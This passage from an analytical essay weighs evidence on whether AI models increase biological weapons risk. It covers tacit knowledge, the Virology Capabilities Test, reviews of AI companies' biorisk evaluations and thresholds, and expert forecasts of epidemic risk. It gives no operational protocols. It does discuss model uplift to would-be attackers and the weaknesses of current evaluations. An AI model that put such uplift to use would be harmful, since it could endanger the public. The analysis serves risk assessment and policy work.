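They propose breaking tacit knowledge down into smaller capabilities, without claiming that experience is useless. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, they think each capability could be made explicit, and that a model might then be able to explain it. On this view, much of what looks like a knack would be instructions that nobody had bothered to write down. This is close to Collins's point that some tacit knowledge is unwritten only by accident.

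Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who set off a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training and learned what he needed from the internet. Written instructions didn't cover everything, so he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems until he succeeded. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

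Breivik is good evidence that a determined amateur can sometimes do without a teacher. But he was chosen as an example because he succeeded, and we don't know how many people tried something similar and gave up. He was also working with chemicals, while Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is largely about the unpredictability of living things. The example also counts slightly against the idea that models make a big difference, because he managed with only the internet.

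Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a biological test case. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users. They studied only the conversations, so their work shows that models can give good advice, as the troubleshooting tests also suggest, but not how many people could follow it.

The June 2025 version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* adds that existing benchmarks overlook how much models might help people who are already skilled. This seems right, and it is a serious gap. Most public debate is about novices, but a biologist with years of experience in a related field needs much less help, and the large laboratory trial included no such biologists.

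SecureBio's interpretation of the VCT supports part of the RAND argument. In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a virologist who worked on the test explains that each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists. The models beat individual virologists, he says, because they learned from scattered papers, forums and patents and so are better at finding that consensus. He compares this to showing a picture of your cells to several colleagues, each of whom knows one technique well. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result.

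SecureBio writes in its post that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". The test covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, and its developers left out some material they considered too hazardous. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether they used language models in their own work. All said no, although almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems.

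AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) makes a bolder argument. It says that none of the few hundred virologists at top programmes has wanted to start a pandemic, but that if models give the same skills to hundreds of millions of people, the probability that someone deliberately starts one rises by orders of magnitude.

Suppose 300 million people use a model but only one in 10,000 could turn its advice into expert-level work. That would be 30,000 people, a hundred times as many as 300 virologists at top programmes. But the comparison assumes that none of the 30,000 could have done the work without the model, and it ignores the many capable biologists elsewhere. The one-in-10,000 figure is also invented, and nobody knows the real one. If it were one in ten million, models would add only 30 people.

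### What Ho and Berg found in the developers' tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI reviewed how eight AI companies tested their models for biological risk. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Ho and Berg argued that a model that does badly on laboratory questions probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much, because benchmarks leave out so much of what happens in reality. By then, models scored close to the maximum on most public biology benchmarks. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative of the common tests, because it is difficult and covers practical knowledge. They found ProtocolQA less informative because it asks models to find a mistake planted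 in a published protocol, and a real attacker could simply look up the correct version.

Outsiders can't tell what companies' private tests measure. Ho and Berg didn't think that fear of spreading dangerous information could explain all the secrecy, since a company could, for example, safely say what range of scores is possible. They also noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little. They found no published biological evaluations from four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

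Even a perfect written test would not measure hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory, two obstacles that sceptics consider important. Such a laboratory is expensive and hard to set up secretly. Ho and Berg consider neither objection decisive, because virologists don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to laboratories.

Before the results of the large trial came out, Ho and Berg warned that a laboratory trial can exaggerate a model's usefulness by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to find. It can also understate that usefulness, because a real attacker might have more time and stronger motivation. Both problems apply to the trial with 153 novices, who had a complete laboratory but only eight weeks.

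SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* has since argued that written tests are still useful as weaker evidence, though it accepts that laboratory trials would be the strongest. Written tests are fast and cheap enough to run on every new model, so they can show when a more expensive trial is worth repeating.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that models give good written advice. They disagree about how much of a weapons project that advice covers.

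Brent and McKelvey think that people can put most of the necessary skill into words if they break it into small enough parts. The experience of Vogel's visiting researcher suggests otherwise, since he still failed at home after a year of personal instruction. The laboratory trial partly supports both views. Growing cells took less mentoring than its researchers had expected, but very few novices completed the whole sequence of core tasks.

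In a recent restatement of the older view, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, argues that threat assessments overrate explicit knowledge and underrate the work of fitting the stages of development together. The difficulty of completing the whole sequence fits this argument. If the argument is right, asking a model about each stage separately will make a project look more feasible than it is. Vogel's *AI and bio-threat assessments* makes the related argument that people assessing biological threats pay too much attention to the technology itself.

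The two sides may also have different projects in mind. The American and Soviet programmes wanted weapons an army could rely on, but a small group that only wanted to hurt people might settle for much less. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly thought a crude nuclear device was possible. An attack therefore probably requires less skill than the state programmes needed, though Aum's failures suggest that even a modest biological project is difficult.

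Researchers disagree about the risk, and it is unclear which side should have to prove its case. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research available at the time, called the studies speculative, and concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate risk. Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, wrote that the remaining barriers "are falling apart" (quoted in Hiebert, *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*). Ho and Berg found the evidence weak but couldn't rule out that models would help amateurs, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking extra precautions. This middle position seems the most reasonable, because proof might not come until there is an attack.

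### How companies turn scores into decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which are meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use biological or chemical weapons. The company applied them because, in its words, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic hadn't published the scoring range. *AI and biological risk*, a 2025 summary of such tests, says that models gave novices meaningful help but stayed below the companies'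 thresholds for significant risk. Anthropic therefore acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, although no result had exceeded its threshold.

OpenAI's reasoning is similar but harder to follow. In early 2025 it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats, a level it calls High capability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it got from the test results to that conclusion, or what results would change its mind. Since July 2025 OpenAI has, as a precaution, treated its leading models as having High capability in biology. Its published evidence is mostly written tests like the VCT and TroubleshootingBench.

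Anthropic now has separate thresholds for AI help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Further high scores on the old tests can do little to change these classifications. A company that already treats a model as High has no further step to take when its next model scores ten points higher on the VCT. It might consider lowering the classification if a model did badly, but a low score has become unlikely. To decide whether a model has reached CB-2, a company needs evidence of how it does on problems that nobody has solved, and troubleshooting questions with agreed answers are poorly suited to providing that.

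Anthropic's 2026 trial with PhD biologists suggests that, on written tasks, AI models can substantially help people who already have laboratory skills. It doesn't show how well those people would do at the bench. Models have also been poor at predicting the results of unpublished experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that they could reliably guide anyone to something new.

The companies' precautions reduce risk only from the models they control. Some open models already roughly match virologists on the VCT, and a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. A group at the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that testing is falling behind the models, partly because biological data are uncertain and tacit knowledge is hard to measure.

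### What forecasters think the risk is

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, or about one in 330. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

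The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the test only after 2030, but it happened within months of the survey. When the institute and SecureBio had five teams of virologists take the test, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the best team. This fits the rough calculation that a panel of virologists would do about as well as o3.

The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. In another scenario, where models had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the models were protected against misuse and companies selling synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the model protections included keeping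 frontier models proprietary, which would require a change from current practice.

Parry and colleagues, at the same institute, later asked a different group of forecasters about the risk of an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The table shows the median forecasts from both surveys and from a separate risk model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

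| Who made the estimate | Scenario | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, 2025 | Baseline | 0.3% |
| 46 experts, 2025 | Models match a top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| 46 experts, 2025 | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| 46 experts, 2025 | The same, with safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| 77 forecasters | Before the laboratory trial's results | 0.3% |
| 65 of the same forecasters | After the results | 0.2% |
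| Forecasters, hypothetical new trial | 25% succeed with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| Governance centre's model, lone attacker | Without and with a 10-point gain in student success, plus other evidence of risk | 0.1% and 0.6% |

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Experts in the earlier one said the risk would be about five times higher if models matched a top team on the VCT. Models then did, but forecasters in the later survey still put the risk at 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. The surveys asked different people, which could explain some of the gap, and some of the later forecasters may have been counting on companies' safeguards. More likely, people who expected the VCT result after 2030 assumed that AI would also have advanced in many other ways by then. The result came early, without those other advances, so the earlier survey's 1.5% is not a good estimate of today's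 risk.

The forecasts are also very uncertain. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After learning the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the results most accurately, the median estimate fell only from 0.18% to 0.10%. Most forecasters evidently gave the trial fairly little weight.

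GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that even a small rise in the annual probability of an epidemic, from 0.1% to 0.6%, would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about two million deaths in a typical epidemic. But the rise depends partly on AI models enabling an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The 2025 trial found no gain in the share of novices who completed the core tasks. Given the number of participants, a true gain of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of the assumed 10-point gain even on simpler tasks.

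### More people who could cause harm, or one who could dominate

The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes between the risk from diffusion, in which capabilities spread to more people, and the risk from amplification, in which capable people become more capable. Most of the evidence here is about diffusion. The novice trials measure it directly, and OpenAI's High category is defined by it. The forecasts are also mainly useful for thinking about diffusion, since they quantify the risk of an epidemic without considering whether anyone would gain from one.

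A lone attacker who caused an epidemic could do enormous damage without gaining any power. An epidemic is useless for conquest because it can spread to the attacker's own side, and killing people doesn't give anyone control of the survivors.

Amplification matters more for dominance, because a state with good laboratories, money and trained staff could use a model to work faster or to look for weapons its rivals had no defence against. CB-2 is the threshold closest to that concern, and Anthropic says its models haven't reached it. Ho and Berg note that specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules may matter more than language models for the worst possible harms, and benchmarks like the VCT don't test those tools.

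Besides the research lead that the argument for dominance already requires, a country with a new weapon would have a decisive advantage only if it could use the weapon without retaliation and keep others from copying it. None of the tests or trials measures whether it could do either. Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded with biological weapons. Both also had nuclear weapons, and neither came to dominate the other because of its biological programme.
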